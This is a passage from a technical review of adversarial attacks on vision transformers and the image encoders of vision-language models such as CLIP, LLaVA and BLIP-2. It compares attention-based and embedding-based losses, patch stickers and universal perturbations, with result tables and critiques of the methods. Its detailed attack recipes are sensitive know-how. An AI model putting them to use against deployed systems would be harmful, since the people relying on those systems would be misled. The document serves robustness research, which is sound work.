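On R101, the attention loss alone almost stops the detector from finding anything, although it has no term for the detections, so adding the output loss has little further effect. On R50, the two losses together do clearly more damage than either alone. Lovisotto and colleagues also tried stickers of 56 × 56 and 48 × 48 pixels. The joint attack was the most damaging in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and sticker size, and practically tied in the other. The attention loss alone was less dependable. With the smallest sticker on R50, precision was 42.19 under the attention loss, 42.08 under the output loss and 34.88 under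 both.

To trace the damage, Lovisotto and colleagues replaced the targeted token in the attacked image with the same token from the clean image. Precision on R101 rose from 2.07 to 48.85 for the joint attack, but only from 31.76 to 33.35 for the output-only attack. The joint attack therefore does nearly all its harm through a single token, while the output-only attack works through other tokens that the sticker also alters. Because the replacement restores both the token's key and its value, the test does not show how much of the harm comes from the extra attention and how much from the content it picks up.

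*Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes a more recent attack on detection transformers that uses an imperceptible perturbation of the image instead of a sticker. The perturbation pushes the encoder's attention towards a chosen pattern, and several quite different patterns substantially degraded detection. Drawing every query to one key is therefore only one way to harm a model through its attention.

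### A loss on the weights after the softmax

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also optimises a sticker to attract attention, but it sums the attention weights the sticker receives after the softmax. It first places the sticker on the image patch that draws the most attention in layer 5 when the model sees the clean image. On 2,500 ImageNet photographs, a single sticker optimised with cross-entropy alone reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 22.12%. Simply adding the attention loss raised accuracy under attack to 63.46%. Accuracy fell to 18.95% only when the two losses were kept from conflicting.

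Their remedy, PCGrad, checks whether the two gradients conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative. Suppose the cross-entropy gradient for two pixels is (3, −1) and the attention gradient is (−1, 3), so their dot product is −6. PCGrad removes the part of the attention gradient that opposes the cross-entropy gradient, which leaves (0.8, 2.4). The sum of the two gradients is then (3.8, 1.4) instead of (2, 2). A step along this sum still improves the attention objective, but without weakening the push toward a wrong label. To first order, it raises the cross-entropy by 10 units, as much as a step along the cross-entropy gradient alone, whereas a step along (2, 2) raises it by only 4.

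Lovisotto and colleagues compared the Patch-Fool attention loss with their own Attention-Fool class-token loss, using the same corner position and PGD with momentum for both. The Patch-Fool loss reduced accuracy to 17.5% on ViT-B and 52.9% on DeiT-B, while the class-token loss reduced it to 0.1% and 13.1%. They attribute the Patch-Fool loss's weaker results to softmax saturation, which leaves almost no gradient for a loss computed on the attention weights.

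This explanation is probably incomplete. A loss with almost no gradient should leave the attack about as strong as cross-entropy alone, but the Patch-Fool loss made it weaker on all six transformers in the comparison. On DeiT-B, it left accuracy 36 points higher than cross-entropy with momentum did. That looks more like the conflict Fu and colleagues saw when they added the losses without PCGrad. Lovisotto and colleagues say they replaced Patch-Fool's optimiser and its choice of position, but not whether they kept PCGrad, so the comparison may partly reflect how they balanced the two losses.

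### What ordinary stickers do to attention

An attention loss adds less to an attack if ordinary attacks already redirect attention. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) found that stickers optimised for cross-entropy alone redirect attention. They used Attention Rollout, which combines the attention maps of successive layers to estimate how much each image patch contributes to the output. In their examples, DeiT's attention shifted towards the sticker.

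Their measurements are less direct because they use the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, not the attention weights themselves. A one-patch sticker covering about 0.5% of the image contained 1.98% of the total gradient in DeiT-small and 0.42% in ResNet50, a convolutional network. The sticker thus had about four times as much influence in DeiT-small as its area would suggest.

Gu and colleagues also trained the two models with the same recipe, so that differences in training could not explain the result. One sticker misled DeiT-small on 61.5% of the images that both models had classified correctly, compared with 30.6% for ResNet50. DeiT-small did better when they applied random damage, such as noise and blur, to 96 of the 196 patches. It failed on 7.4% of the images, compared with 18.2% for ResNet50. DeiT seems able to ignore a patch that carries no useful information, but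 not one that an attacker has optimised to attract attention.

Two further comparisons support the role of attention. MLP-Mixer, which splits the image into patches like a ViT but has no attention, had a failure rate of 31.4%, close to that of ResNet50. Swin, a transformer in which each patch attends only to others in a small window, was also about as robust as the convolutional networks. These models also differ from DeiT in other ways, so neither comparison fully isolates the effect of attention.

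Yuan, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked models that label every pixel (*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, 2024). They placed a 150 × 150 pixel sticker in a corner and tried to replace each category in the image with a wrong one. The overlap between the model's output and the attacker's chosen labels was 5.86% for a convolutional encoder, 20.81% for Swin and 79.16% for DeiT, all with the same segmentation head. Global attention spread the sticker's influence across the image even though the attack had no attention loss.

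These results seem to conflict with the finding that little of the ordinary gradient flows through the attention weights. But each token supplies both a key and a value, so an attack that greatly changes a token to alter its value will usually change its key as well, and a sticker allows changes that large. Gu and colleagues also ran their attack for 10,000 steps, which gives small gradients more time to add up.

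The optimiser may explain as much of an attack's success as the loss does. Fu and colleagues reduced DeiT-small's accuracy to 7.41% with cross-entropy alone and a sticker in a random position. They used only 250 steps, but their steps were larger than Gu and colleagues' and they used a different optimiser, Adam. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, 38.5% of the images classified correctly before the attack were still classified correctly after 10,000 steps. The two groups trained and tested their models differently, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap is much larger than the 3 points that Fu and colleagues gained on DeiT-B by adding their attention loss.

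### A wrong label with a misleading explanation

Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, pursue two aims with one perturbation. Their attack, A-SAGE, should make a model choose the wrong label and also make the heatmap that explains the choice misleading. It changes the whole image by at most 16/255 per colour value, in 12 steps. The attacker minimises

L = L_class + 0.4 L_attn + 0.6 L_lrp

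The first term lowers the correct class's score, its probability and its lead over the strongest wrong class. L_attn is the negative average entropy of the attention weights, so minimising it spreads each token's attention more evenly. Attention-Fool does the opposite when it concentrates attention on one token.

L_lrp acts on a relevance map, not on an attention map as defined here. AttnLRP computes the relevance map by tracing the model's prediction back to the image patches. Zheng and colleagues mark the patches with the highest relevance in the clean image. L_lrp is the average relevance of those patches in the attacked image minus the average relevance of the other patches, so lowering it moves relevance from the object to the background.

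The additional aims did not visibly reduce the attack's success at changing the label. When Zheng and colleagues attacked the same model on which they had optimised the perturbation, the attack produced a wrong label for 99.8% to 100% of 1,000 images, depending on the model. Several attacks that target only the label did about as well. With success rates this close to 100%, the experiment could not detect a gain from the additional aims, and it showed little sign of a loss. A trade-off might appear at a perturbation budget smaller than the 16/255 used here.

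An ablation on other models leaves more room for differences. Zheng and colleagues optimised perturbations on a version of DeiT and measured success on a range of models:

| Loss | Transformers | Convolutional networks | Networks without attention or convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 75.97 | 30.62 | 59.78 |
| + attention entropy | 79.92 | 36.50 | 64.55 |
| + relevance | 80.04 | 36.85 | 64.95 |
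| All three | 83.01 | 39.90 | 68.20 |

Each extra term raises the success rate, and the two together raise it further. The 83.01% for transformers is the average of Zheng and colleagues' results on eight models, including 100% on the DeiT model they used to create the perturbations. Without that model, the average is about 80.6%. The attention and relevance terms account for only part of A-SAGE's lead over its competitors. FDAP, a recent attack that disrupts features, averages 59.5% on the same eight models, and A-SAGE beats it by 16 points with the classification loss alone.

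The evidence that the explanations become misleading is weaker. After the attack, the relevance maps had a cosine similarity of about zero with the clean ones. This shows that the maps changed, but not that a person would find the new ones convincing. Zheng and colleagues support the claim that the maps are misleading with selected examples, such as an image of an espresso that a model labels as eggnog while the heatmap highlights the froth.

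### From image models to VLMs

The image encoders in CLIP and LLaVA compute attention in the same way as these classifiers, so the same attacks are worth trying on them. CLIP compares images with text through the class token, so Attention-Fool's class-token loss is a natural choice. LLaVA receives the patch tokens instead, so the closer analogy is DETR, which also uses tokens from the whole image.

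The size of the effect does not carry over from one model to another. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture and differ mainly in training, yet the class-token loss without momentum lowered accuracy by 10.9 points on one and 2.3 on the other. CLIP's encoder was trained in yet another way, so its vulnerability has to be measured separately.

A tighter limit on pixel changes can also change the result. When Fu and colleagues limited changes within one patch to 8/255, DeiT-small's accuracy was 66.83%, compared with 6.25% when the pixels could take any value. The 6.25% figure matches their result for cross-entropy alone, so these tests probably did not include the attention loss. At 8/255, DeiT-small was also more accurate than ResNet50, which reached 51.16%. Gu and colleagues found the reverse for two smaller models at about the same limit. Altering one patch misled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of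 images and ResNet18 on 2.9%. Neither group tested what an attention loss adds when the attacker can change all patches slightly, which is the usual setting for attacks on VLMs.

Cross-entropy also measures progress towards the wrong answer, which an embedding loss does not. An attention loss might therefore add more to an embedding loss than to cross-entropy, or it might duplicate the embedding loss, since both disturb the encoder without regard to the task. Silva and colleagues test the two losses together on vision-language encoders, applying the attention loss after the softmax and only to the last layer. When Lovisotto and colleagues restricted Attention-Fool's loss to the last layer instead of all 12, the attack weakened, and accuracy rose from 0.1% to 1.0% on ViT-B and from 19.3% to 25.4% on DeiT-B.

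## The direct comparison: attention loss, embedding loss and both

Silva and colleagues attacked the same encoders with an attention loss, an embedding loss and a combination of the two. Their attack changes only the image and uses no labels, captions or knowledge of the task, so they could test the same three variants on classification, retrieval, captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. They compared which variant did the most damage to each task.

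### The attention loss

The attention loss compares two attention maps from the encoder's last layer, A for the clean image and A′ for the attacked one. It multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products:

L_attn = (1/n²) Σ A(h, r, c) · A′(h, r, c)

The sum runs over all heads h and all pairs of patch tokens r and c, where n is the number of patches. It skips the class token's row and column. Minimising the loss pushes each patch to attend less to the patches it originally attended to most. Silva and colleagues chose the last layer because earlier layers did slightly worse in preliminary tests, but they give no figures for those tests.

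Suppose one patch token gives the class token a weight of 0.1 and three patches weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. On the clean image this row contributes 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.41. If the attack reverses the three patch weights, the contribution falls to 0.16. If it moves almost all the attention to the class token and leaves 0.01 for each patch, the contribution falls to 0.009. Silva and colleagues say they aim to make the attacked attention orthogonal to the clean attention, which would mean a sum of zero. Softmax weights are always positive, so the sum cannot reach zero, but sending attention to the class token brings it very close. It is unknown whether their perturbations did this, because they show the attacked attention only in a picture.

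The class token matters even more if the clean attention is uniform. With 196 patches and a class token, every weight is then 1/197, and a row contributes about 0.0051. The contribution stays at about 0.0051 even if the attack changes the attention completely by concentrating the whole row on a single patch. Only moving weight to the class token lowers it, and moving half the weight there halves it. A row that starts with nearly all its weight on one patch contributes almost 1, about 200 times as much. The loss therefore comes mostly from tokens with concentrated attention. Because the loss uses the weights after the softmax, the attention of these tokens also barely responds to small changes in the scores.

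### The embedding loss and its sign

The embedding loss is the Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked embeddings:

L_emb = ‖E − E′‖

Silva and colleagues then add a positive multiple of this distance to the attention loss and minimise the total. Taken literally, that would pull the attacked embedding towards the clean one, the opposite of their stated aim.

Silva and colleagues almost certainly did not run the attack this way. Minimising the distance on its own would leave the embedding where it was, yet their embedding attack misled a classifier on 97.9% of images. The combined attack also did about 12 points better on classification than the attention attack, which would be unlikely if its second term had been undoing the damage. Attacks of this kind usually minimise the negative of the distance. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), for example,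 describes an encoder attack that does this with the mean squared distance. Silva and colleagues say their code is available, and it should show which form they used.

The exact form of the embedding loss matters because Silva and colleagues also describe it in words as a dot product to be minimised, which is a different objective. If a clean embedding is (3, 4) and the attacked one is (6, 8), the distance between them is 5, but both point in the same direction. CLIP compares images and captions by angle, so this change would not affect its answers. An attack that maximises the distance can use part of its perturbation budget on such changes, while one that minimises the dot product would not lengthen the vector in this way.

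Silva and colleagues also do not specify whether E, the embedding they take from a layer of the vision encoder, contains the class token, the patch tokens or both.

### How the combined attack weighs the two

The two losses can differ greatly in size, so Silva and colleagues recompute the weight of the embedding loss at every step. Assuming the corrected sign, the combined loss is L_attn − βD, where D is the distance between the embeddings and β = L_attn/D. If L_attn is 0.02 and D is 10, for example, β is 0.002.

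With this weight, the two terms always cancel and the combined loss is zero. The attack can still make progress if it treats β as a constant when it computes the gradient, which is

∇L_attn − (L_attn/D)∇D = L_attn · ∇log(L_attn/D)

The balancing rule therefore gives equal importance to equal relative changes, so lowering the attention loss by 5% counts as much as raising the distance by 5%, whatever the task. This is a sensible default for an attacker who does not know the task, but it may not be the best weighting for a particular one. Silva and colleagues report no other weighting, so their results do not show how strong an attack combining the two losses can be.

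While D is close to zero, a small absolute change in it is a large relative change, so the embedding term dominates. This phase is probably brief. Silva and colleagues run 250 iterations of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel to the size of its recent gradients, with an initial learning rate of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the first step changes most of them by about 0.01, or 2.5/255. That exceeds the smaller of the two budgets, 2/255, so under that budget most pixels reach their limit at once. The remaining iterations can only change whether each pixel ends up at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between.

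### Results on each task

Silva and colleagues used a budget of 2/255 for classification and retrieval and 8/255 for the other tasks. For segmentation and depth, they attacked DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels or text. The arrows show whether higher or lower values mean more damage.

| Task and measure | Encoder | Budget | Clean | Attention | Embedding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
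| Classification, success rate ↑ | ViT-B/16 | 2/255 | – | 86.4% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| | ViT-B/32 | 2/255 | – | 85.5% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| | ViT-L/14 | 2/255 | – | 83.5% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| COCO text retrieval, success at rank 1 ↑ | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2/255 | – | 97.10% | 99.81% | 99.81% |
| Flickr30K text retrieval, success at rank 10 ↑ | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2/255 | – | 74.80% | 97.36% | 97.66% |
| Zero-shot classification, accuracy ↓ | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 8/255 | – | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
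| COCO captions by BLIP-2, CIDEr ↓ | CLIP ViT-L | 8/255 | 1.2912 | 0.0788 | 0.1936 | 0.0716 |
| Flickr30K captions by BLIP-2, CIDEr ↓ | CLIP ViT-L | 8/255 | 0.6741 | 0.0350 | 0.1361 | 0.0332 |
| Segmentation, overlap ↓ | DINOv2 ViT-S | 8/255 | 0.420 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| | DINOv2 ViT-B | 8/255 | 0.450 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.009 |
| Depth estimation, error ↑ | DINOv2 ViT-S | 8/255 | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.46 |
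| | DINOv2 ViT-B | 8/255 | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.34 |

The embedding loss did more damage on tasks that need one answer for the whole image, such as classification and retrieval, while the attention loss did more on captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. The combined attack did about as much damage as the stronger single loss on each task, and where it did more, the difference was small.

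On ViT-B/16, adding the attention loss to the embedding loss raised the success rate from 97.9% to 98.4%. In Silva and colleagues' zero-shot classification test, the gain was one image out of 1,000. Their retrieval results cover two datasets, both search directions and three ranks, for a total of 12 comparisons. The combined attack beat the embedding attack in seven, tied in two and lost in three, and its largest gain was 0.52 points.

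The combination's most consistent advantage over the attention loss is in captioning, where it produced worse captions on both datasets by all eight scores that Silva and colleagues report. But these scores are all computed on the same captions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments. The advantage is also slight. On COCO, CIDEr was 0.0788 with the attention loss and 0.0716 with the combination. On depth estimation, the combination did a little less damage than the attention loss on both encoders.

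Silva and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so differences this small could come from the choice of images or from the optimiser. Many of the scores are also close to their limits, which leaves little room for improvement. On the smaller DINOv2 model, the embedding loss removed 94% of the segmentation score and the attention loss removed 98%, so the segmentation would be useless in either case. A smaller budget would have made the variants easier to tell apart.

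The better argument for the combination is that it was never far behind the better single loss, trailing by at most 0.04 in depth error and 0.12 points in retrieval. Using only the attention loss would have made the attack 12 to 15 points less effective on classification than the combination. Using only the embedding loss would have raised the larger DINOv2 model's depth error to 1.07, compared with 1.34 for the combination. The combination is therefore a reasonable choice when the attacker does not know what the encoder's output will be used for.

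Attacks that use knowledge of the task can still do more damage than attacking both targets together. PGD with access to the correct labels succeeded on 99.9% of images on ViT-B/16. DepthPGD, which attacks the depth model's output directly, raised the error to 2.60 and 2.74 on the two DINOv2 models, far above any of the three variants. In segmentation, however, the combined attack matched the task-specific SegPGD, which left an overlap of 0.010 on both encoders. In zero-shot classification, the combined attack lowered accuracy to 0%, as did the three strongest competing attacks, which also had access to the text.

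### The comparison with SGA and Co-Attack

Silva and colleagues also compared their variants with Co-Attack and SGA, two attacks developed for models that match images with text. Co-Attack pushes the embeddings of an attacked image and caption away from those of the original pair. SGA lowers the similarity between an image and its matching captions, and uses altered copies of the data so the attack doesn't depend on a single pairing. Both can perturb the text as well as the image.

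In COCO text retrieval at rank 1, SGA succeeded on 99.85% of images and Co-Attack on 97.98% when they perturbed both image and text. When they perturbed only the image, their rates were 97.30% and 94.93%. The combined attack reached 99.81% without changing or reading the text, nearly matching the joint version of SGA and beating both image-only versions.

The attention loss contributed little to this lead. The embedding loss alone also reached 99.81%, while the attention loss alone reached 97.10%, slightly less than image-only SGA. On Flickr30K at rank 10, the attention loss reached 74.80%, well below the 83.64% of image-only SGA.

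The gap is much larger in captioning. At 8/255, the combined attack lowered BLIP-2's CIDEr on COCO from 1.2912 to 0.0716, while SGA lowered it only to 0.8806 and Co-Attack to 0.9810. For a photograph of a skier, the captions under SGA and Co-Attack still mention skis and snow. Under the attention loss, pictures of skiing, doughnuts and plates of food get captions such as "A bunch of grapes in a glass of water".

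Silva and colleagues attribute the greater damage to attacking both embeddings and attention, but the embedding loss alone lowered CIDEr to 0.1936, about 85% of the way from SGA's score to the combined attack's. Most of the advantage must therefore come from something other than attention. A likely reason is that SGA and Co-Attack target the similarity between an image and a caption, which CLIP computes from the class token, whereas BLIP-2 extracts much richer features from the encoder. SGA and Co-Attack are therefore weak baselines for captioning, though they are fair competitors in retrieval.

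### Why the better target depends on the task

Silva and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each task requires. Classification and retrieval need a good overall representation of the image, so damaging the embedding hurts them most. Captioning, segmentation and depth estimation depend on relations between objects or pixels, so they get worse when the attack disturbs how tokens attend to one another.

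There is a simpler possibility, which they do not discuss. In the encoder's last layer, the class token collects information through its own row of the attention map, but the attention loss covers only the rows through which patch tokens collect information from other patches. No attention step follows the last layer, so changes to the patch tokens there cannot reach the class token. A classifier that reads only the class token, like the standard ViT, would give the same output if only the patch tokens' last-layer attention changed. A segmentation model reads the patch tokens, so every one of those rows affects its output.

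The separation is not complete. A patch's key helps determine how much attention it gets from the class token and from the other patches, so an attack that changes the keys affects both. The perturbation also passes through every earlier layer before it reaches the last one, and it disturbs the class token on the way. These side effects must be strong, since the attention loss still misled the ViT-B/16 classifier on 86.4% of images. But the attention loss causes them only indirectly, which may be why it is less effective against classifiers than the embedding loss.

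One could test this by adding the class token's row to the attention loss. If this closed the gap on classification, the cause would be which tokens the loss covers, not the nature of the task. Lovisotto and colleagues' results on ViT-B hint at this, since their stickers did slightly more damage when the attention loss used only the class token's query instead of all queries. Their results on DeiT-B were mixed.

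The captioning results fit this explanation less well. BLIP-2 usually drops the encoder's last layer and uses the output of the layer before it. In that configuration, the attention maps of CLIP's last layer don't affect the caption, so a loss on these maps can damage captions only by changing the earlier layers. The attention loss still did more damage than the embedding loss. If Silva and colleagues used this configuration, their captioning result shows that a loss on last-layer attention is effective at disturbing the features of earlier layers, but not that the caption depends on the disturbed attention.

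The missing detail about the embedding loss allows another explanation. If E was the class token, the embedding loss attacked the token used for classification, while the attention loss attacked the patch tokens used for segmentation. The choice of tokens would then explain why the results depend on the task, and that dependence would be weak evidence about attention. This choice can have a large effect: on LLaVA, Mei and colleagues found that attacking the patch tokens damaged captions much more than attacking the class token.

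Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, ran a similar comparison on DINOv2. They attacked the class token, the patch tokens or both, and measured the damage to a classifier and a segmentation model on PascalVOC, a set of labelled photographs. These are the scores after each attack, in per cent:

| Tokens attacked | ViT-S, classification | ViT-S, segmentation | ViT-B, classification | ViT-B, segmentation |
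|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Both | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |

On segmentation, attacking the class token was less effective than attacking the patch tokens. The poor segmentation results that Silva and colleagues report for their embedding attack could therefore come from applying the embedding loss to the class token.

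The classification results fit less well with a sharp division between whole-image and spatial tasks. Attacking the patch tokens did more damage than attacking the class token even in classification, which needs only one answer per image. Some DINOv2 classifiers use an average of the patch tokens along with the class token, which would make this less surprising. Pulfer and colleagues also found that attacking both kinds of token did less damage than attacking the patch tokens alone, so adding a target can weaken an attack even when both targets are embeddings.

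Silva and colleagues' experiments also make it hard to isolate the effect of the task. Most of their whole-image tests use a budget of 2/255 and CLIP or an ordinary ViT classifier, while their segmentation and depth tests use a budget of 8/255 and DINOv2. Which loss works better might therefore depend on the budget or on how the encoder was trained, rather than on the task. Zero-shot classification is the only whole-image task they tested at 8/255, and the embedding loss still did better there. It reduced accuracy to 0.1% on each of two CLIP encoders, compared with 1.0% and 1.2% for the attention loss. The budget alone is thus unlikely to explain the pattern, but the difference between the losses in this test is only about ten images per encoder.

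### How strong was the embedding attack?

A weak baseline embedding attack can make the attention loss look better than it is. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) had already published an embedding attack, EmbedAttack, on the same two DINOv2 models, with the same datasets and the same budget of 8/255. Silva and colleagues cite EmbedAttack as an attack that needs no knowledge of the task, but leave its scores out of their comparison.

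EmbedAttack also maximises the Euclidean distance between clean and attacked embeddings. For segmentation and depth estimation, it acts on the patch tokens. It starts from random noise and takes 20 steps of PGD, whereas Silva and colleagues use 250 iterations of Adam.

| Attack | Segmentation, ViT-S | Segmentation, ViT-B | Depth error, ViT-S | Depth error, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
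| EmbedAttack | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 1.29 |
| Silva and colleagues, embedding | 0.026 | 0.044 | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| Silva and colleagues, attention | 0.008 | 0.010 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Silva and colleagues, both | 0.008 | 0.009 | 1.46 | 1.34 |

Attacking attention loses most of its advantage when compared with EmbedAttack on segmentation and depth, the tasks on which Silva and colleagues found attention to be the better target. The segmentation scores are practically the same. For depth, EmbedAttack did more damage than all three of Silva and colleagues' variants on the smaller encoder, but less than their attention and combined attacks on the larger one.

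The comparison is not exact, because the two groups may have used different segmentation and depth models on top of DINOv2, and these could respond differently to the same attack. The clean scores and the scores for SegPGD and DepthPGD match to the precision that both groups print. The models could have been the same, or Silva and colleagues could have taken these reference scores from Kowalczuk and colleagues. Running EmbedAttack on Silva and colleagues' models would remove the doubt. Until someone does, Silva and colleagues' segmentation results are weak evidence that attention is a better target than embeddings, since a simple attack on the patch tokens does about as well.

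Depth estimation shows that a task can use more than one kind of token. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained a segmentation model that uses only the patch tokens, but their depth model attaches the class token to every patch token before it predicts a distance. An attack on either kind of token can therefore change the depth prediction everywhere in the image.

For captioning there is no equally close comparison, but related experiments suggest that an embedding attack can do more damage than Silva and colleagues' version did. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the image encoder of Google's PaliGemma by lowering the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features. They measured the size of the perturbation by its root mean square over the image instead of its largest value. A perturbation of about 2.6/255 lowered CIDEr on COCO from 1.314 to 0.164, and one of about 4.5/255 lowered it to 0.036.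 The second score is lower than any that Silva and colleagues obtained on COCO, where their budget allowed changes of up to 8/255. This shows that an attack can reach such low scores without an attention loss, but not that Pulfer and colleagues' loss is better, because PaliGemma and BLIP-2 may not be equally easy to attack.

The optimiser can also make a large difference. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) attacked PaliGemma's encoder with the same kind of loss and a budget of 3/255. Ordinary PGD lowered SPICE, another caption score, from 24.85 to 12.24. SIA, which averages the gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image, lowered it to 5.79 in the same number of steps. On BLIP-2, Silva and colleagues' embedding loss left SPICE at 5.90 on the same scale, and adding the attention loss reduced it to 2.52. Switching from PGD to SIA and adding the attention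 loss each cut the score by more than half, but SIA did so without a new target. An attention loss may therefore work partly by helping the search for a damaging perturbation, which a better optimiser could also do.

Silva and colleagues could have examined this by reporting how far each variant moved the embeddings, but their published scores measure only the damage to each task.

No independent group appears to have repeated the three-way comparison. Belousov and colleagues tested six tasks on DINOv2 and PaliGemma a year later, but used only losses on the task's output or on the embeddings. *PA-Attack* (2026) uses attention to guide an attack on the encoder. In its published examples, the encoder's attention still covers the main subject during the attack, and does so more completely than under an older encoder attack. Silva and colleagues' attention loss is meant to do nearly the opposite,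 so the *PA-Attack* results cannot confirm or refute theirs.

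## Experiments that change which part of the encoder is attacked

Silva and colleagues compared a loss on one layer's attention weights with a loss on the encoder's output. An attacker can also define a loss on a layer's queries, keys or values. Comparing these targets tests whether attention weights are the best place to attack inside the encoder, and shows how much damage an attacker can do by moving the output alone.

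### Weights, queries, keys and values

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) attacked the four components separately in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*. Their attack, VEV-UAP, adds the same pattern of pixel changes, called a universal perturbation, to every image. They optimised each pattern on 200,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 16/255. The loss was the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the clean and attacked versions of the chosen component. They applied this loss to early, middle, late or all layers of the encoder.

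They then asked each VLM to name the main object in 1,000 other photographs. An attack succeeded if the cosine similarity between the model's answers to the clean and attacked images, measured in CLIP's text encoder, fell below a threshold, apparently 0.9. Even two answers to the same clean image can fall below it. In the main experiments this happened for 9.4% of images with LLaVA-1.5, 3.5% with InstructBLIP and 20.4% with Qwen2.5-VL, so an attack with a success rate near these values had almost no effect. The table gives the success rates in per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP.

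| Target | LLaVA-1.5, early | Middle | Late | All | InstructBLIP, early | Middle | Late | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 65.8 | 88.3 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.1 | 67.5 | 20.4 | 18.4 |
| Queries | 60.7 | 35.8 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 36.3 | 92.3 | 25.6 | 18.4 |
| Keys | 81.4 | 48.0 | 16.3 | 15.8 | 35.9 | 91.5 | 25.8 | 21.7 |
| Values | 65.5 | 93.6 | 36.2 | 21.8 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 66.4 | 40.5 |

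Attacking the values of the middle layers worked best on both models. On Qwen2.5-VL, it scored 96.0%, compared with 92.1% for queries, 90.2% for keys and 80.2% for attention weights in the same layers.

Values were not always the best target. In the early layers of LLaVA-1.5, attacking keys was about 16 points more effective than attacking values. When the loss covered all layers of that model, weights were a better target than values. The choice of layers mattered more than the choice of component. On LLaVA-1.5, moving the value loss from the middle to the late layers lowered success by 57 points, while replacing values with weights in the middle layers lowered it by only 5.

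Computing the loss on all layers, including the middle ones, reduced the success of the attack on LLaVA-1.5's attention weights from 88.3% to 31.0%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to dilution. An average over layers weights a change in any layer equally, whether or not the language model is sensitive to it. Suppose the budget allows a change that raises the distance by 0.5 in the late layers or by 0.3 in the same number of middle layers. Maximising the averaged loss favours the late layers, even if only the middle ones affect the answer.

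Kim and colleagues tested which changes reach the language model by comparing its internal state just before it begins to answer, with and without the attack. On LLaVA-1.5, the cosine similarity between the two states was 0.410 after the attack on middle-layer values and 0.757 after the attack on middle-layer weights. On InstructBLIP, attacking queries, keys and values gave nearly equal similarities of 0.730, 0.739 and 0.733. Kim and colleagues also used this measure to choose the layers for their final attack, such as layers 14 to 17 of the 24 in LLaVA-1.5's encoder. Choosing the layers therefore required the language model, although optimising the perturbation requires only the encoder.

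They argue that early layers handle local detail, middle layers do most of the combining of information, and late layers work on the combined result. Values carry the content that attention passes on, so corrupting them in the middle layers should spread the damage widely. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not test it separately.

### Why values suit a universal perturbation

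The value attack may succeed for a more specific reason, which Kim and colleagues do not discuss. If a perturbation adds the same vector c to every key in a head, all the scores of a given query q change by the same amount, q·c/√d. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the attention weights do not change. If the perturbation adds c to every value instead, every output changes by c, because the attention weights for each query sum to one.

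A loss on keys can therefore rise without any effect on the model, whereas a shift shared by all values always changes the output of the head. A universal perturbation cannot adapt to the content of an image, so much of what it can achieve is probably a shift common to many tokens and images. Kim and colleagues' pictures of the value vectors are consistent with this. After the attack, different images produce nearly the same pattern of values, with stripes in the same positions.

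This could explain why keys were a poor target in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, but not why they were a good one in InstructBLIP. In InstructBLIP, softmax saturation may have made the loss on the attention weights less effective than losses on queries and keys, as Lovisotto and colleagues' argument predicts. But the order was reversed in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, so the experiment does not settle which form of attention loss is better.

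It also lacks a comparison that would isolate the role of the values. Each layer computes its queries, keys and values from the same tokens, so a perturbation that changes the values has already changed those tokens, and usually the attention weights too. The value loss is in effect a loss on the features that enter a middle layer, after multiplication by that layer's value matrix. Kim and colleagues did not attack those features directly. If such an attack worked as well, the depth of the target would matter more than the use of value vectors.

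*V-Attack* (2025) also supports targeting values, but its goal is to change a chosen part of an image's meaning. It describes value features as disentangled, meaning that different pieces of content are easier to alter separately. Its method enhances the value features, then uses text to guide the change, and raises the average attack success rate by 36% over the baselines. Features that make precise edits easier may not be the best target for an attacker who only wants to cause errors, so this result complements VEV-UAP but doesn't confirm it.

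### Middle layers and the last layer

Attacking late-layer attention weights succeeded on only 29.7% of images with LLaVA-1.5 and 20.4% with InstructBLIP. Silva and colleagues, however, preferred the last layer and severely damaged captions by attacking its weights. Differences between the attacks could explain these seemingly conflicting results.

The most important difference is that Silva and colleagues optimised a new perturbation for each image, while Kim and colleagues used one pattern for all images. Silva and colleagues' optimiser could therefore find whatever changes in the earlier layers redirected attention in a particular image, and damage the captioning model's features in the process. Kim and colleagues' pattern had to redirect late-layer attention in every image, although that attention depends on what each image shows. Their larger budget does not make up for this restriction.

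The two teams also used different losses to measure the change in attention. Kim and colleagues' late group contains several layers, so its result is an average over layers that might respond differently on their own.

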